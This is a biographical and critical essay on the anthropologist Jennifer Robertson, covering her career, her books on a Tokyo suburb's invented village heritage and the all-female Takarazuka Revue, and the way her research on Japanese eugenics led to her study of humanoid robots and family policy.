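# Jennifer Robertson, anthropologist of Japan: career, books and the path to robots

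## Education, university posts and editorial work

Jennifer Robertson is an American anthropologist of Japan. She taught at the University of Michigan from 1991 and became professor emerita there in January 2020. Her own books are about a suburb of Tokyo, a theatre company in which women play all the roles, and the place of robots in Japanese family life. The last, *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), is probably the most likely to attract readers from outside Japanese studies.

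Anthropology is by definition the study of human beings, but anthropologists have lately widened it to include relations between people and non-human things. A reviewer for the University of Tokyo (2020) counted Robertson's book as a contribution to that work from the Japanese side. In a 2010 interview, Tomoko Tamari, managing editor of the journal *Body & Society*, asked Robertson what had made her start on robots. Robertson answered that almost all her topics come from what ordinary people are doing, and that robots had filled the Japanese media and world expositions for a decade. She added that in the United States and Britain the military pays for so much of robotics, out of public view, that anthropologists there were perhaps slower to notice its everyday side. The University of Michigan's robotics profile, *Jennifer Robertson*, lists her interests as robot rights and human rights, robot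 ethics, design, gender, therapy and caregiving.

Robertson's work involves both ethnography and historical anthropology. An ethnography is an account of how a group of people live, based on long, close observation among them. Bronislaw Malinowski, who worked among Pacific islanders in the 1910s, is usually considered the founder of this approach. The introduction to his first ethnography set out a fieldwork method that, according to a review of *Doing Fieldwork in Japan*, remained both programmatic and problematic for decades. Historical anthropology combines fieldwork among living people with research in archives and old texts. Tokyo College's *Jennifer ROBERTSON* describes her as a "historical anthropologist/anthropological historian", and both labels fit her work. In 1982, for example, she gave a conference paper on the farming manuals of the Edo period (1603 to 1868), titled "Japanese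 Ethnography in the Edo Period". The title presents the manuals' writers as ethnographers of their own countryside.

### Training

Robertson told Tamari that she lived in the Tokyo suburbs for ten years, until her early teens. Her parents were artists who had gone to Japan in the mid-1950s to study printmaking. She first planned to become a restorer of Asian art, so she studied the history of art at Cornell University, earning a BA in 1975. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2019), she wrote her honours thesis on *Otsu-e*, the cheap folk pictures that painters in the town of Otsu sold to travellers. She then became more interested in what she calls "the social production of art and artifacts" than in the objects themselves, and anthropology seemed the better place to study it.

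Robertson's next degree was an MA in Asian studies at the University of Hawaii in 1977, with a thesis on how the Shingaku movement taught and organised its followers. Shingaku, "learning of the heart", was a popular moral movement that Ishida Baigan, a former merchant's clerk, began in Kyoto in 1729. He drew on Confucian, Buddhist and Shinto ideas and lectured to townspeople on honesty, thrift and the moral worth of ordinary trades. His successors spread the teaching across Japan through a network of lecture halls. Robertson published an article on the movement's organisation in 1979, spoke in Tokyo that year on its women disciples, and wrote about them again in a 1991 book chapter.

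After her time in Hawaii, Robertson worked at Gakushuin University in Tokyo from 1978 to 1981, translating and editing reports for an international project on traditional technology. For part of that time she also held a Japanese government scholarship for research on premodern popular culture. She then returned to Cornell, where she received an MA in anthropology in 1983 and a PhD in 1985. Her dissertation was an ethnography of Kodaira, a city in the western suburbs of Tokyo.

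Robert J. Smith, one of the leading American anthropologists of Japan in the decades after the war, chaired Robertson's doctoral committee. Her dissertation title, "The Making of Kodaira; Being an Ethnography of a Japanese City's Progress", reads like a deliberate response to the subtitle of Smith's 1978 study, *The Price of Progress in a Japanese Village*, though she may not have intended it that way. The committee also included J. Victor Koschmann, a historian of Japanese thought, which made it a sensible combination for a student who wanted to use both archives and fieldwork in the same book.

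### University posts

After her doctorate, Robertson held short appointments at Cornell and Ithaca College, and then a two-year one at Williams College in Massachusetts. From 1988 to 1991 she was an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. She moved to Michigan in 1991 as an associate professor with tenure and became a full professor in 1997.

Anthropology remained Robertson's main department, but she also held titles in other fields. In 2010 she became professor of the history of art, thirty-five years after her BA in the subject. She also held professorships in women's studies from 1991 and in art and design from 2010, which she lists as "non-budgeted", meaning they carried no share of her salary. Michigan's Robotics Institute made her an affiliate in 2015, which gave her a recognised place among engineers, though she was a social scientist and had not retrained as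 an engineer.

Robertson directed Michigan's Center for Japanese Studies in 1993 and 1994, soon after arriving at the university. From 2009 to 2011 she was president of the Society for East Asian Anthropology, a section of the American Anthropological Association. Much of her editorial work was an attempt to bring together two audiences, specialists on Japan and anthropologists.

Since retiring, she has been an affiliate professor of anthropology and Japan studies at the University of Washington in Seattle. She is also an affiliated member of Tokyo College, a University of Tokyo institute that hosts scholars from abroad, and spent October and November 2023 there.

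### Editorial work: Japan in the mainstream of anthropology

Robertson told Tamari that her self-appointed mission was "to mainstream Japanese Studies in the discipline and academy". She saw a problem in how universities organise some scholars by region and others by discipline. A specialist on Japan can spend a whole career writing for other specialists on Japan, while other anthropologists build their theories on cases from elsewhere. Robertson wanted Japan to be recognised as a place where one could form general hypotheses about human life, so she published most of her work outside the journals devoted to Japan.

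Her journal articles support this. Her two articles in *Monumenta Nipponica*, a Japan journal edited in Tokyo, are from 1979 and 1984. Later ones appeared in *American Ethnologist*, *Signs*, *Body & Society* and *Medical Anthropology*, among other journals. But many of her book chapters appeared in collections about Japan. Other scholars have felt the same pressure. Ogawa and Seaton, who wrote the *Introduction* to the collection *New Frontiers in Japanese Studies*, devoted its first part to rethinking Japanese area studies, including a chapter on exporting theory "made in Japan".

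Her largest editorial project was *A Companion to the Anthropology of Japan* (2005), a volume of more than 500 pages in a Blackwell series of handbooks. The publisher describes it as both a reference work for scholars and a main text for university courses. It has 29 chapters in six parts. A long part on cultures, histories and identities follows Robertson's introduction. It opens with Katsumi Nakao on the imperial past of Japanese anthropology and goes on to majority culture, Koreans in Japan, class, company management, dress and gender. The next two parts cover places (the countryside, Tokyo, theme-park versions of foreign countries) and the institutions that form people, from kindergartens to sport and magazines. The fifth part, "Body, Blood, Self, and Nation", includes Robertson's own chapter on blood, kinship and eugenic marriage and Emiko Ochiai's on the *ie*, the traditional household.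 The last part joins religion to science and ends with Margaret Lock on Japanese responses to new medical technologies. None of the chapter titles mentions robots, on which Robertson published her first article two years later.

Robertson called her introduction to the *Companion to the Anthropology of Japan* "Putting and Keeping Japan in Anthropology". According to Wolfram Manzenreiter's German-language review of the book (2007), her argument starts from two Americans who wrote about Japan. John Embree lived in a Japanese village in the mid-1930s and described what he found there. Ruth Benedict wrote *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), still perhaps the best-known book on Japanese culture, without ever going to Japan. She worked during the war from interviews with Japanese immigrants and from films and printed material. Manzenreiter calls the pair opposite extremes of anthropology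 after Malinowski. Robertson proposed "bricolage", a French word for making something out of the materials to hand. She used it almost as a rule of method, by which a researcher should know the language and culture well and be able to handle texts and archives critically. This describes both historical anthropology and her own training.

Manzenreiter, a scholar of Japan in Vienna, wrote the most detailed assessment. He admired Robertson for putting the volume together in only two years and thought the individual chapters on the whole very good. But most of the contributors were British or American, and he suspected that Robertson had chosen people she already knew. He may have had a point, since Sabine Frühstück, who wrote the chapter on gender, had published a book two years earlier in a series that Robertson edited. Taking up Robertson's own term, Manzenreiter objected that a bricoleur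 can only use what is available, so the plan has gaps if invited authors decline or drop out. He missed chapters on communication technologies, alcoholism, neighbourhood associations and the popular culture industry. The last complaint is a little unfair, since Shuhei Hosokawa's chapter is about popular entertainment and the music business. Manzenreiter also found the order of the chapters hard to follow, with the one on cinema placed among others about the body.

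These objections concern how the handbook was assembled and leave the rule of method more or less unaffected. Another of Manzenreiter's remarks is more relevant to Robertson's aim, which was for the contributors to show what the study of Japan offers to theory and method in mainstream anthropology. He thought that they did not always succeed and that many did not openly try, though he did not think the chapters worse for that. If he is right, the *Companion* was more successful as a guide to research on Japan than as an argument to other anthropologists that their field needed such research. He still recommended it to every institute of Japanese studies, though not to private buyers at that price, and thought that it did very well at unsettling simple assumptions about the country.

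Other reviews were shorter and more favorable. An English-language review of *A Companion to the Anthropology of Japan* called it "a groundbreaking collection" and expected its readers to be people interested in postwar Japanese society, again a specialist audience. The publisher quotes a review in *Current Anthropology*, a leading general journal in the field, that called the book "creative, informative, and conscientiously argued". This is some evidence that the book received attention outside Japanese studies, but publishers choose such quotations to sell books, and the full review would need to be checked before relying on it.

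*Same-Sex Cultures and Sexualities*, which Blackwell published at about the same time (the publisher gives 2004, Robertson 2005), is a general anthropological reader. Robertson wrote the introduction, "Sexualizing Anthropology's Fields", and reprinted her essay on Yoshiya Nobuko, a popular twentieth-century Japanese novelist who lived openly with another woman. Students who read the book for a course on sexuality would therefore meet a Japanese case even if they were not studying Japan.

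*Politics and Pitfalls of Japan Ethnography* (2009) is about researchers' conduct, and its subtitle lists reflexivity, responsibility and anthropological ethics. Reflexivity means a researcher's attention to how her own background and position affect what she sees and what people tell her. Robertson had written what she called "a pithy polemic" on this subject in 2002. The book seems to have grown out of a special issue of the journal *Critical Asian Studies* with the same title, which she guest-edited in 2007.

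Robertson also created a book series, *Colonialisms*, at the University of California Press in 1999 and ran it until she ended it in 2010. Most scholarship on empire had dealt with European powers. She wanted books on imperial practices that began outside "the West", which she hoped would unsettle simple oppositions such as East and West or coloniser and colonised. Her plan extended to transnational corporations and cyberspace, but the five titles she lists, a small number for eleven years, are on more traditional subjects. Ming-Cheng Lo wrote on doctors in Taiwan under Japanese rule, Frühstück on the control of sexuality in modern Japan, and E. Taylor Atkins on how Japanese colonisers viewed Korean culture. Eve Troutt Powell and Heather Sharkey each wrote on the Sudan, which Egypt and Britain ruled together. The series treats Japan, like Egypt, as one empire among others, which is perhaps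 the clearest example of what Robertson meant by mainstreaming.

Her longest editorial commitment was to *Critical Asian Studies*, which grew out of the movement of American Asia scholars against the Vietnam War. She became its Japan editor in 2007 and still held the post in 2019. According to Tokyo College, she has since given it up and sits on the editorial board. The journal also published several of her articles, including her first on robots. From 2012 to 2016 she was on the board of *American Anthropologist*, the main journal of the American Anthropological Association.

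### The count of seven books

Short biographies of Robertson regularly credit her with "seven books". The University of Michigan's staff profile, Tokyo College and the Asia-Pacific Journal's *Jennifer Robertson* all give this figure without explaining it. The total probably combines three monographs she wrote herself (1991, 1998 and 2018), the Japanese translation of the second (Tokyo, 2000) and three edited volumes (2005 and 2009), all listed in her 2019 *Curriculum Vitae*.

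The number depends on what is included. Elsewhere in the same document, Robertson mentions a volume she edited at Gakushuin in 1981, *The Role of Arts and Literature in Social Development*, which would make eight. Japanese and Korean translations of her robot book were expected when she or Tokyo College last described them, and these would also count if the 2000 translation does.

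## The first two books: a Tokyo suburb and an all-female theatre

### *Native and Newcomer* (1991)

Kodaira is a commuter city about 26 kilometres west of central Tokyo. In 1940 it was a farming village of about 8,600 people, and by the late 1970s about 153,000 lived there. Robertson (1991), in *Native and Newcomer*, describes how city hall tried to give its residents a common past. She had spent eight years of her childhood in Kodaira and lived there again from June 1983 to August 1985 for her doctoral fieldwork. She planned to study how people founded farming villages in the Edo period. A colleague in Tokyo suggested the region, and she ended up in her old neighbourhood mostly because she found a suitable apartment there. The location turned out to be lucky for her research, because city hall was trying to create a village community of its own.

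Robertson took the title of her dissertation from Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans; Being a History of a Family's Progress* (1925), so any echo of Smith's book about a Japanese village is probably a coincidence. Stein listened to people until she noticed what they kept repeating. Robertson did much the same in a city, and the word she kept hearing was *furusato*. It literally means "old village", but people use it more in the sense of "home" or "native place".

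Furusato-zukuri, or "old-village making", was a national movement before Kodaira made it policy. It spread after the oil shocks of the early 1970s, which ended Japan's years of rapid growth. Advertisers used the word *furusato* to sell sake, and the Ministry of Finance used it with pictures of shrine festivals to sell savings bonds. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party adopted it in 1984, after local governments had found it useful. By then over three quarters of Japanese people lived in urbanised areas, and many had no old village to miss. Robertson calls their mood a "nostalgia for nostalgia". She warns against seeing furusato-zukuri as a government plot to bring back the pre-war order, since local environmentalists and other opponents of the government liked the word too.

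Robertson notes that people usually write *furusato* in phonetic script, without the characters for "old" and "village", which makes it easier to attach the word to a suburb. Kodaira's officials said the city "had become" (*naru*) a sprawling dormitory town, as if by itself, but that residents must now "make" (*tsukuru*) it into a furusato. This choice of verbs meant nobody had to take the blame for the sprawl. She also noticed that male writers often linked the old village with a mother's love, at a time when many married women had paid jobs. In her view, these writers wanted women to look after traditional values that men had chosen.

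**Natives and newcomers**

In Kodaira, natives are descendants of the farmers who settled the area in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and they made up about 1 per cent of the population in 1985. Newcomers are the families of office and factory workers who arrived from the late 1950s onwards. In the Edo period, a newcomer became an old-timer after living there for several years and doing some work for the village. After the war, the newcomer label became permanent. Local publications called natives "children of the soil" and newcomers "children of Kodaira", names that sound friendly but keep the two groups separate.

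Natives did not let newcomers join the parishes of their shrines and temples. In 1967 a newcomer complained to the mayor that the fire brigade was short of hands but accepted only natives, and that nobody told newcomers when the fire drills took place. Robertson points out that Edo-period villages had let even ostracised households help to fight fires. The natives had been selling land to developers since the early 1920s, and most no longer lived mainly by farming, so they were not simply defending an old way of life.

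City hall had financial as well as social reasons to worry about these divisions. Only a little over half of newcomer households definitely planned to stay, and the city needed a stable tax base. In 1972 it issued a citizens' charter that praised the "intrepid pioneering spirit" of the first settlers, and at about the same time it began to call the city Furusato Kodaira. A council formed in 1975 to put the charter into practice ran clean-up days, a punctuality campaign and walking tours of historical sites. From 1980 the city also built Green Road, a 21-kilometre tree-lined path around its edge, so that residents could follow in the footsteps of their "pioneering ancestors", although almost none of them were descended from the pioneers.

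**The citizens' festival**

The main event of the policy was the citizens' festival, which city hall started in 1976. It imitates a Shinto shrine festival, but an executive committee under a city department runs it. When Robertson was there, natives held most of the seats on the organising committee. The city budgeted 3.8 million yen for the 1983 festival, and neighbourhood associations and local clubs added smaller sums.

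Robertson's description of the parade in October 1984 is probably the best part of the book. Over a thousand children came first, with home-made versions of the portable shrines used at shrine festivals. Three were shaped like Mickey Mouse and two like Australian frilled lizards, which were popular in television commercials that year. Rows of older women in kimono danced behind them. Next came marching bands, scouts, mounted police, the mayor in a red convertible and Miss Kodaira in a white one. Natives came last, carrying the heavy, lacquered shrines of their own parishes. They drank beer at the rest stops, took a very long time and finally charged at the delighted crowd.

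These last shrines were there to make the festival look authentic, but they were empty because the parade route lay outside the native parishes. At a shrine festival, the portable shrine holds a deity, who purifies the parish as the bearers carry it through the streets. The natives knew the shrines were empty and thought less of the festival for it. None of the dozen or so newcomers Robertson asked knew. A priest still performed a purification ritual, although strictly speaking there was nothing to purify.

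Adult newcomers could help with the children's shrines but could not carry the real ones, so the organisers invited natives of neighbouring cities to make sure there were enough bearers. City hall considered getting a shrine for the newcomers, possibly a rented one, but put this off because it feared rowdiness and because a city-owned shrine would look like a return to the pre-war union of Shinto and government. The festival's official purpose was to "intertwine the hearts of 150,000 residents", but the parade showed everyone who belonged to which group. Robertson thinks that furusato-zukuri depended on the difference between natives and newcomers, because city hall could only offer newcomers a living past if the natives remained visibly native.

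**How the city remade its past**

Robertson's chapters on the Edo period give her strongest evidence that people in Kodaira remade the past for present purposes. The name Kodaira dates only from 1889, when the Meiji government merged seven villages. A farmer, Ogawa Kurobei, began the oldest of them, Ogawa-mura, in 1656. City hall now honours him as the ancestor of all the city's residents, and in 1976, the year of the first citizens' festival, the city restored the grand entranceway of the Ogawa house as a cultural treasure. But in 1662, nine of his settlers petitioned against him on behalf of the rest. They complained that he kept their pay for transporting goods by horse and lent them, at interest, money the government had meant as emergency aid. They said that four farmers a day had to do odd jobs at his house, and that eight had to carry him in a palanquin on the way to Edo. They also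 claimed that 64 households had collapsed, with wives and children sold as slaves. On the surviving figures, that would mean a loss of 78 per cent of the population, so Robertson thinks more settlers had probably come than the records show.

City officials also admired the *kyodotai*, a village community in which farmers shared land and labour. One official told Robertson that the city had deliberately chosen this idea as a feature of rice-growing life. But Ogawa-mura had no rice paddies. Its farmers grew dry crops on long, separate strips, and each household cleaned its own stretch of the canal.

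The officials did not always mind such mistakes. In 1975 a member of the city assembly objected to the charter's preamble, which described the area as a wasteland before the farmers came, because people had lived there up to 20,000 years earlier. The mayor answered that modern development began with Ogawa-mura and that the wording was "suitable as is". Attitudes to the farmers had changed quickly. When Kodaira became a city in 1962, officials replaced many of the old village names because they sounded rustic, and campaigned against "Kodaira Time", the farmers' relaxed attitude to being on time. Ten years later, the farmers' ancestors were a model for everyone, although the charter still included a call for punctuality.

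**Reception and weaknesses**

One journal review of *Native and Newcomer* stresses how urban the movement was and describes it as concerned with old village life rather than old villages. This is right about Kodaira but a little too strong for the country as a whole, because Robertson also describes depopulated villages that sold "honorary" membership to city people for about 10,000 yen a year. Honorary villagers could pick mushrooms and plant rice without having to live from farming.

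The book is weaker on what newcomers thought of all this. Robertson says she is interested in public representations of furusato rather than private memories. This is a reasonable limit, but readers learn much more about what city officials wanted residents to feel than about whether they felt it. The city's own evidence was poor. Analysts of a 1974 survey of 66 people found that 67 per cent had a "local-place consciousness", but they reached that figure only by counting people who had said something slightly different.

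Some of Robertson's symbolic readings also go somewhat beyond her evidence. The officials from Kodaira wore green jackets with blue trim, and the mayor of its sister city wore blue with green. She calls this reversal "clearly" intentional but does not cite anyone who planned it. Her main argument rests instead on the petition, the charter and the rules about who could carry which shrine.

### *Takarazuka* (1998)

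Robertson first saw the Takarazuka Revue on stage in April 1985, while she was living in Kodaira. In Okazu's *Interview with Anthropologist Dr. Jennifer Robertson* (2016), she recalled that her family had owned one of its records when she was a child, and that she had later noticed its tall, confident stars on television. The show impressed her, but she wanted to study the company because of the closeness between the actors and their mostly female fans.

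Kobayashi Ichizo, a railway businessman, founded the all-female company in 1913 in Takarazuka, a hot-spring town near Osaka on one of his lines. The book's publisher, University of California Press, calls the company a "novel counterpart" to Kabuki, where men play all the roles. The company is famous for lavish love stories in foreign settings. Hankyu, the corporation that grew out of Kobayashi's railway, still owns it. Hankyu sold its baseball team in 1988 but kept the revue, which made a great deal of money. Robertson spent more than a decade on fieldwork and archival research for the book.

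**Learning to be a man or a woman**

Performers first train at the company's own music school, where each student receives a stage gender based on her height, build, face, voice, personality and, to some extent, her own preference. Robertson calls this a "secondary" gender, to distinguish it from the one received at birth. Performers rarely change stage gender while they are with the company, according to Bibliolore, a blog about music research. In a 2005 lecture, Robertson linked the revue to robots.

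An *otokoyaku*, or "man-role player", develops her own style of masculinity. Robertson told Okazu that these performers usually study several male actors or celebrities and blend what they admire in them. An otokoyaku's partner is called a *musumeyaku*, literally a "daughter-role player", because the ideal woman on this stage is young and innocent. The musumeyaku also has to learn her role, adjusting her femininity so that the otokoyaku looks more masculine beside her. The company often gives the part of a sexually experienced woman, such as Scarlett O'Hara in *Gone with the Wind*, to an otokoyaku instead.

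**Upholding and unsettling the rules**

Kobayashi advertised the revue as wholesome family entertainment and did not intend to challenge anyone's ideas about gender. In its early decades, both men and women came. He also thought that actresses who had played men would understand their husbands better after retiring and marrying. This was the "good wife, wise mother" ideal that Robertson had already encountered in furusato-zukuri.

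But Kobayashi could not control how audiences interpreted what they saw. In "The Politics of Androgyny in Japan", a 1992 article that prepared the way for the book, Robertson argues that people have used androgyny both to support and to subvert the dominant images of women and men. Audiences can see an otokoyaku as an ideal man, kinder and better looking than the men at home, or as a woman who does things women are not supposed to do. Robertson thinks much of her appeal comes from the second view. Gerald Figal (2000), in his review of *Takarazuka*, found the argument convincing. In his account, the company put on a patriarchal text, and its fans and critics wrote a lesbian or anti-patriarchal subtext into it, whether they meant to or not.

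One piece of evidence is an exchange of letters between Kobayashi and Ashihara Kuniko, a 1930s star whose fans called her "older brother". American University's *Gender Ambivalent Shojo Dream Worlds* describes Kobayashi warning her not to let younger students use masculine words for "I" and "you" offstage. Ashihara replied that he need not worry, because they were all ordinary girls. Robertson suggests that Kobayashi may have written the reply himself and published both letters to reassure the public. This is a guess, but the warning alone shows he thought the performers might keep acting like men outside the theatre.

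Robertson told Okazu that for at least thirty years most fans had been women in their thirties or older, many married. She thinks the stereotype of the "young girl" fan survives because many critics, especially men, cannot explain why mature women would be infatuated with an otokoyaku. She found that many fans admired the otokoyaku as a woman who succeeded on stage at things society did not let women do. She admits that it is much harder to know how this affected their everyday lives.

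**The revue and the empire**

Robertson's article "Mon Japon" (1995) is about the revue as an instrument of Japanese imperialism. Its title plays on *Mon Paris*, the company's 1927 hit, in which the cast travelled through several foreign countries in a series of short scenes. In the 1930s and during the war, the company used this form for shows about the parts of Asia that Japan ruled or hoped to rule, with Japanese women playing the local people. Robertson calls this "cross-ethnicking", by analogy with cross-dressing. She argues that the shows helped audiences at home imagine the empire as colourful, friendly and naturally under Japanese leadership. Kobayashi also had direct ties to the state, as minister of commerce and industry in 1940 and 1941.

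The purpose of such shows is easier to establish than their effect on audiences. People who could read a love story against its author's wishes could perhaps do the same with propaganda. This part of the research still makes *Takarazuka* more than a story about fans who outwit a company, because the same performers could loosen ideas about women and help promote an empire. Hori Chieko translated the book into Japanese with Robertson's help, under a title that means "Dancing Imperialism".

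**Prizes and later research**

Robertson wanted readers outside Japanese studies, and *Takarazuka* won prizes in two other fields. She lists the Ruth Benedict Prize (1998), from the Society of Lesbian and Gay Anthropologists, and the Kurt Weill Prize (1999), for scholarship on music theatre. The American Society for Theatre Research also gave the book an honourable mention for its Barnard Hewitt Award in 1999.

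Later scholars have kept arguing about how much freedom the revue offers. Michelle Johnson, whose essay Bibliolore summarises, compares pictures of otokoyaku over time and finds that they shifted from looking convincingly male to looking more androgynous. The male management may have started this change, but Johnson thinks it gave the performers new ways to express themselves. The shift fits Robertson's account, which dates the company's experiments with a more "gender neutral" otokoyaku from the late 1960s.

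Gargallo (2023), in *Un “entreacte” de fronteres transcendibles*, is more cautious. She sees the theatre as disputed ground between conventional ideals of love and queer hopes, and compares the result to an intermission, a short break from the limits of gender. If she is right, most of the effect ends with the show. Robertson's research suggests that some of it lasted longer. She found that the revue had encouraged a subculture of butch and femme women offstage, with its own clubs and communities. But when Takarazuka City began to offer certificates to same-sex couples in 2015, she told Okazu that this had much more to do with its progressive mayor than with the theatre. Still, the first couple to apply for a similar certificate in Shibuya, a ward of Tokyo, included a former otokoyaku.

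## From eugenics to robots, 1995 to 2008

Robertson came to study robots gradually, through her research on eugenics, meaning attempts to "improve" a population by controlling who has children and with whom. She had come to eugenics through her research on the Japanese empire, which began with her work on the Takarazuka Revue. The dates of her grants and lectures show these changes fairly closely.

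### Colonialism and "blood"

In the autumn of 1995 Robertson held two grants for research on the "cultural strategies of Japanese colonialism". She took the subject to Berlin the following year as a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study. According to the institute's *Jennifer Robertson, Ph.D*, her project there was about Japanese policy in the "South Seas" in the 1930s, including its emotional side. But her colloquium in May 1997, "Beauty and Blood", was about the reform of bodies and "race" in imperial Japan.

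Kim and Copeman (2026), in *Blood*, describe blood as both a vital substance and a powerful symbol, which anthropologists have long studied as a metaphor for kinship, nation and race. The metaphor was awkward for the Japanese empire, which ruled Taiwan from 1895 and Korea from 1910. Officials wanted the people there to become Japanese in some sense, but if being Japanese was a matter of blood, it was hard to see how they could. If they married Japanese people, their children would have mixed blood. Robertson gave a paper on this problem in 2000, titled "To Mix or Not to Mix".

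She developed the argument in *Blood Talks* (2002). Around 1900, she argues, Japanese reformers began to apply scientific ideas and methods to the nation and to individuals, whom they hoped to turn into "New Japanese". She calls this ideal "eugenic modernity" and thinks it took definite shape in the empire. Reformers used eugenics to connect biology with kinship and with the belief that human bodies could be remoulded. They promoted "pure-bloodedness" and marriage within the ethnic nation, and gave old stigmas a modern form. Leprosy is probably a good example, since many Japanese had long believed that it ran in families, and in 2004 Robertson lectured on discrimination against its sufferers.

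Some eugenicists favored intermarriage over purity. In the 1880s Takahashi Yoshio proposed that Japanese men marry Western women to have taller and stronger children, an idea the political theorist Kato Hiroyuki attacked. According to *Intermarriage and Motherhood* (2022), an article in a Yonsei University journal, the American birth control advocate Margaret Sanger gave 13 lectures in Japan in 1922, which led to widespread discussion of birth control and eugenics. From the 1920s onwards, eugenics was a common topic in the popular media as well as in academic writing.

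The popularity of eugenics in Japan is a little surprising, because British and American eugenicists ranked the Japanese below Western peoples. Sumiko Otsubo and James Bartholomew point out in *Eugenics in Japan* (1998) that although most Japanese geneticists followed Mendel, many enthusiasts for eugenics believed, like the French naturalist Lamarck, that parents could pass on traits they had acquired during their lives. On that view, anything that makes the parents healthier could also improve the race. This helps explain why Robertson could later treat vitamins and blood tonics as "edible eugenics".

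The historian Kristin Roebuck dates the strongest concern with purity later than Robertson does. She argues that defeat and occupation after 1945 made race-based eugenics more relevant in Japan while it was losing scientific credibility elsewhere. One of her examples is a medical researcher named Mamiya, who found abnormal haemoglobin in two of 179 "mixed-blood" children and in none of 3,000 other Japanese. From these two cases he concluded that this was a problem for "race hygiene" that "we cannot take lightly". Roebuck's account is compatible with Robertson's, since an ideal can form under an empire and grow stronger after the empire ends. But it suggests that Japan's later preference for robots over immigrants may owe as much to the 1950s as to the imperial period.

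### Miss Nippon as a cyborg

By 1997 Robertson was lecturing on the wartime Miss Japan, or Miss Nippon, contest. Her lecture titles in January and February 1999 still referred to "beauty, blood and body", but on 29 March, at the University of Pittsburgh, she called the lecture "Japanese Cyborg". She kept "cyborg" in the title of the article, "Japan's First Cyborg?", published in *Body & Society* in 2001.

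A cyborg is usually a human being with mechanical or electronic parts. Robertson's subtitle refers to "wartime technologies of beauty, body, and blood", so she seems to count eugenics as a technology. An ideal woman whom experts had designed to a national standard would then be an engineered body, even if she had no artificial parts. With the question mark in her title, Robertson perhaps concedes that this stretches the word "cyborg". In a 2009 lecture, she discussed Miss Nippon's face again, together with *minzoku eisei*, or racial hygiene.

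Beauty contests of this period did not always follow a purely Japanese ideal. Tribune Company's press photograph *Western ideas of comeliness guide Japanese in choosing beauty queen* (1934) shows a row of women before the judges of a Miss Nippon pageant. The caption describes the women as dancers from Tokyo and the jury as thirty men. This may be a different contest from the one Robertson studied. If the headline is right, though, the judges used Western standards to choose a woman to represent Japan, which fits badly with a belief in pure blood.

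Eugenicists had been interested in women's bodies well before the war. Otsubo (2005) describes Osawa Kenji, a professor of medicine at Tokyo University who thought arranged marriage would make it easier for the Japanese to adopt eugenics. Families already made enquiries about a prospective bride or groom, so presumably they could ask about heredity too. Otsubo sees this as a typical response to Western-inspired modernity, in which reformers presented local customs as "traditions" that suited the new science. Robertson later made a similar point about robots and the traditional family.

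### Lectures and grants, 2004 to 2008

In the spring of 2004, Robertson was still lecturing on eugenics without bringing in robots. Her usual talk, "Talking Feet", was about eugenics as a kind of performance, and in one version she promised to explain why "eugenics" is not a bad word in Japan. On 22 November 2004, she gave a lecture at Michigan called "Robots and Reproduction: The Eugenics of Japanese Modernity". Its subtitle closely resembles the phrase "eugenic modernity" from two years earlier. She seems to have taken up robots as a new case for an argument she already had.

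On 20 October 2005 she gave two talks at the University of Minnesota, "Robots and Reproduction" again and "Robot Revue: Anthropometry as Performance in the Takarazuka Revue". Anthropometry is the measurement of human bodies. Eugenicists used it to define racial and physical types, and engineers need it to set the proportions of humanoid robots, which have bodies roughly like human ones. It is also relevant to the revue, whose school considers height and build when it decides who will play men.

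In March 2006, at a conference on eugenics in Los Angeles, Robertson called the new development "third-wave eugenics". From April, most of her robot lectures did not have "eugenics" in their titles. She spoke on "Robot Nation" in Michigan and then, in May, on "Robo sapiens japanicus" in Washington. Her first grant specifically for robots came from Michigan's Center for Japanese Studies. It funded research on the development of humanoids in Japan and covered the summer of 2006 and the winter of 2007.

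Robertson continued to work on eugenics. From April to August 2007 she held a Fulbright grant in Tel Aviv to compare ideas of blood and nation-building in Israel and Japan. In 2008 the National Endowment for the Humanities supported her for eight months in Tokyo to work on "humanoid robots, cyborg eugenics, kinship and the new Japanese family". That description is perhaps the best evidence that she regarded these subjects as a single project. When Tamari interviewed her two years later, she was completing a book on Japanese colonialism, eugenic modernity and humanoid robots.

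### The posthuman family

Robertson published her first article on robots, "Robo sapiens japanicus: Humanoid Robots and the Posthuman Family", in *Critical Asian Studies* in 2007. She uses "posthuman" to mean a condition in which people and machines live closely together and begin to merge. She mainly argued that Japanese politicians and engineers were using new technology to preserve old values, above all the extended family under a male head. She took much of her evidence from Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that described family life with robots in 2025.

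She set out the same reasoning for general readers in *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), an essay for The American Interest. It starts with Japan's population, which had a birth rate of about 1.3 and was more than a fifth over 65. According to a projection from 1995, Japan would need more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force the same size. Politicians did not want that. Robots could look after old people and small children and help with the housework, and the government hoped that married women would then have more babies.

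Robertson thinks this plan avoided the obvious alternative of treating women as valuable workers. The share of Japanese women in the labour force fell from about 55 per cent in 1965 to 49 per cent in 2006. The New Japan Women's Association blamed the low birth rate on the cost of education, a shortage of childcare, long working hours and insecure jobs. A household robot might help a little with childcare, but it would not help with the other problems.

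The other half of Robertson's argument is about why families might accept robots as members. She attributes much of this to Shinto, in which vital forces called *kami* can be present in trees, animals and things people make, such as dolls and robots. She also told Tamari that Japanese households had historically valued competence over biology in choosing an heir, and often adopted one if their own children seemed less capable. In theory, then, a sufficiently intelligent robot could one day become the head of a household. She compared Japan to a "cyber Olduvai Gorge", after the site in Tanzania famous for early human fossils, because new types of human and robot were emerging there together.

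This part of her argument has aged less well than her analysis of policy. In the American Interest essay she repeated a market forecast of more than 18.6 million household robots by 2016, by which time each Japanese household was likely to own at least one. She later told Daniel White, in an interview about her robot book, that apart from the Roomba vacuum cleaner, most robots for civilian consumers were one-off prototypes. She also warned both anthropologists and engineers against adding to the hype. Her article is therefore better evidence of what officials wanted Japanese families to become than of how they would live.

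Selma Sabanovic (2014), who studies robotics and culture, supports the political side of Robertson's argument, citing her for the point that visions of advanced technology can reproduce conservative social values. But she raises doubts about the cultural side. She cites cross-cultural research that challenges the belief that the Japanese are uniquely accepting of robots, and studies suggesting that government, industry and universities have worked to present robots as a natural part of Japanese culture. If those studies are right, the appeal to Shinto may be partly a product of the publicity that Robertson was criticising.

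### "Eugenic cybernetics"

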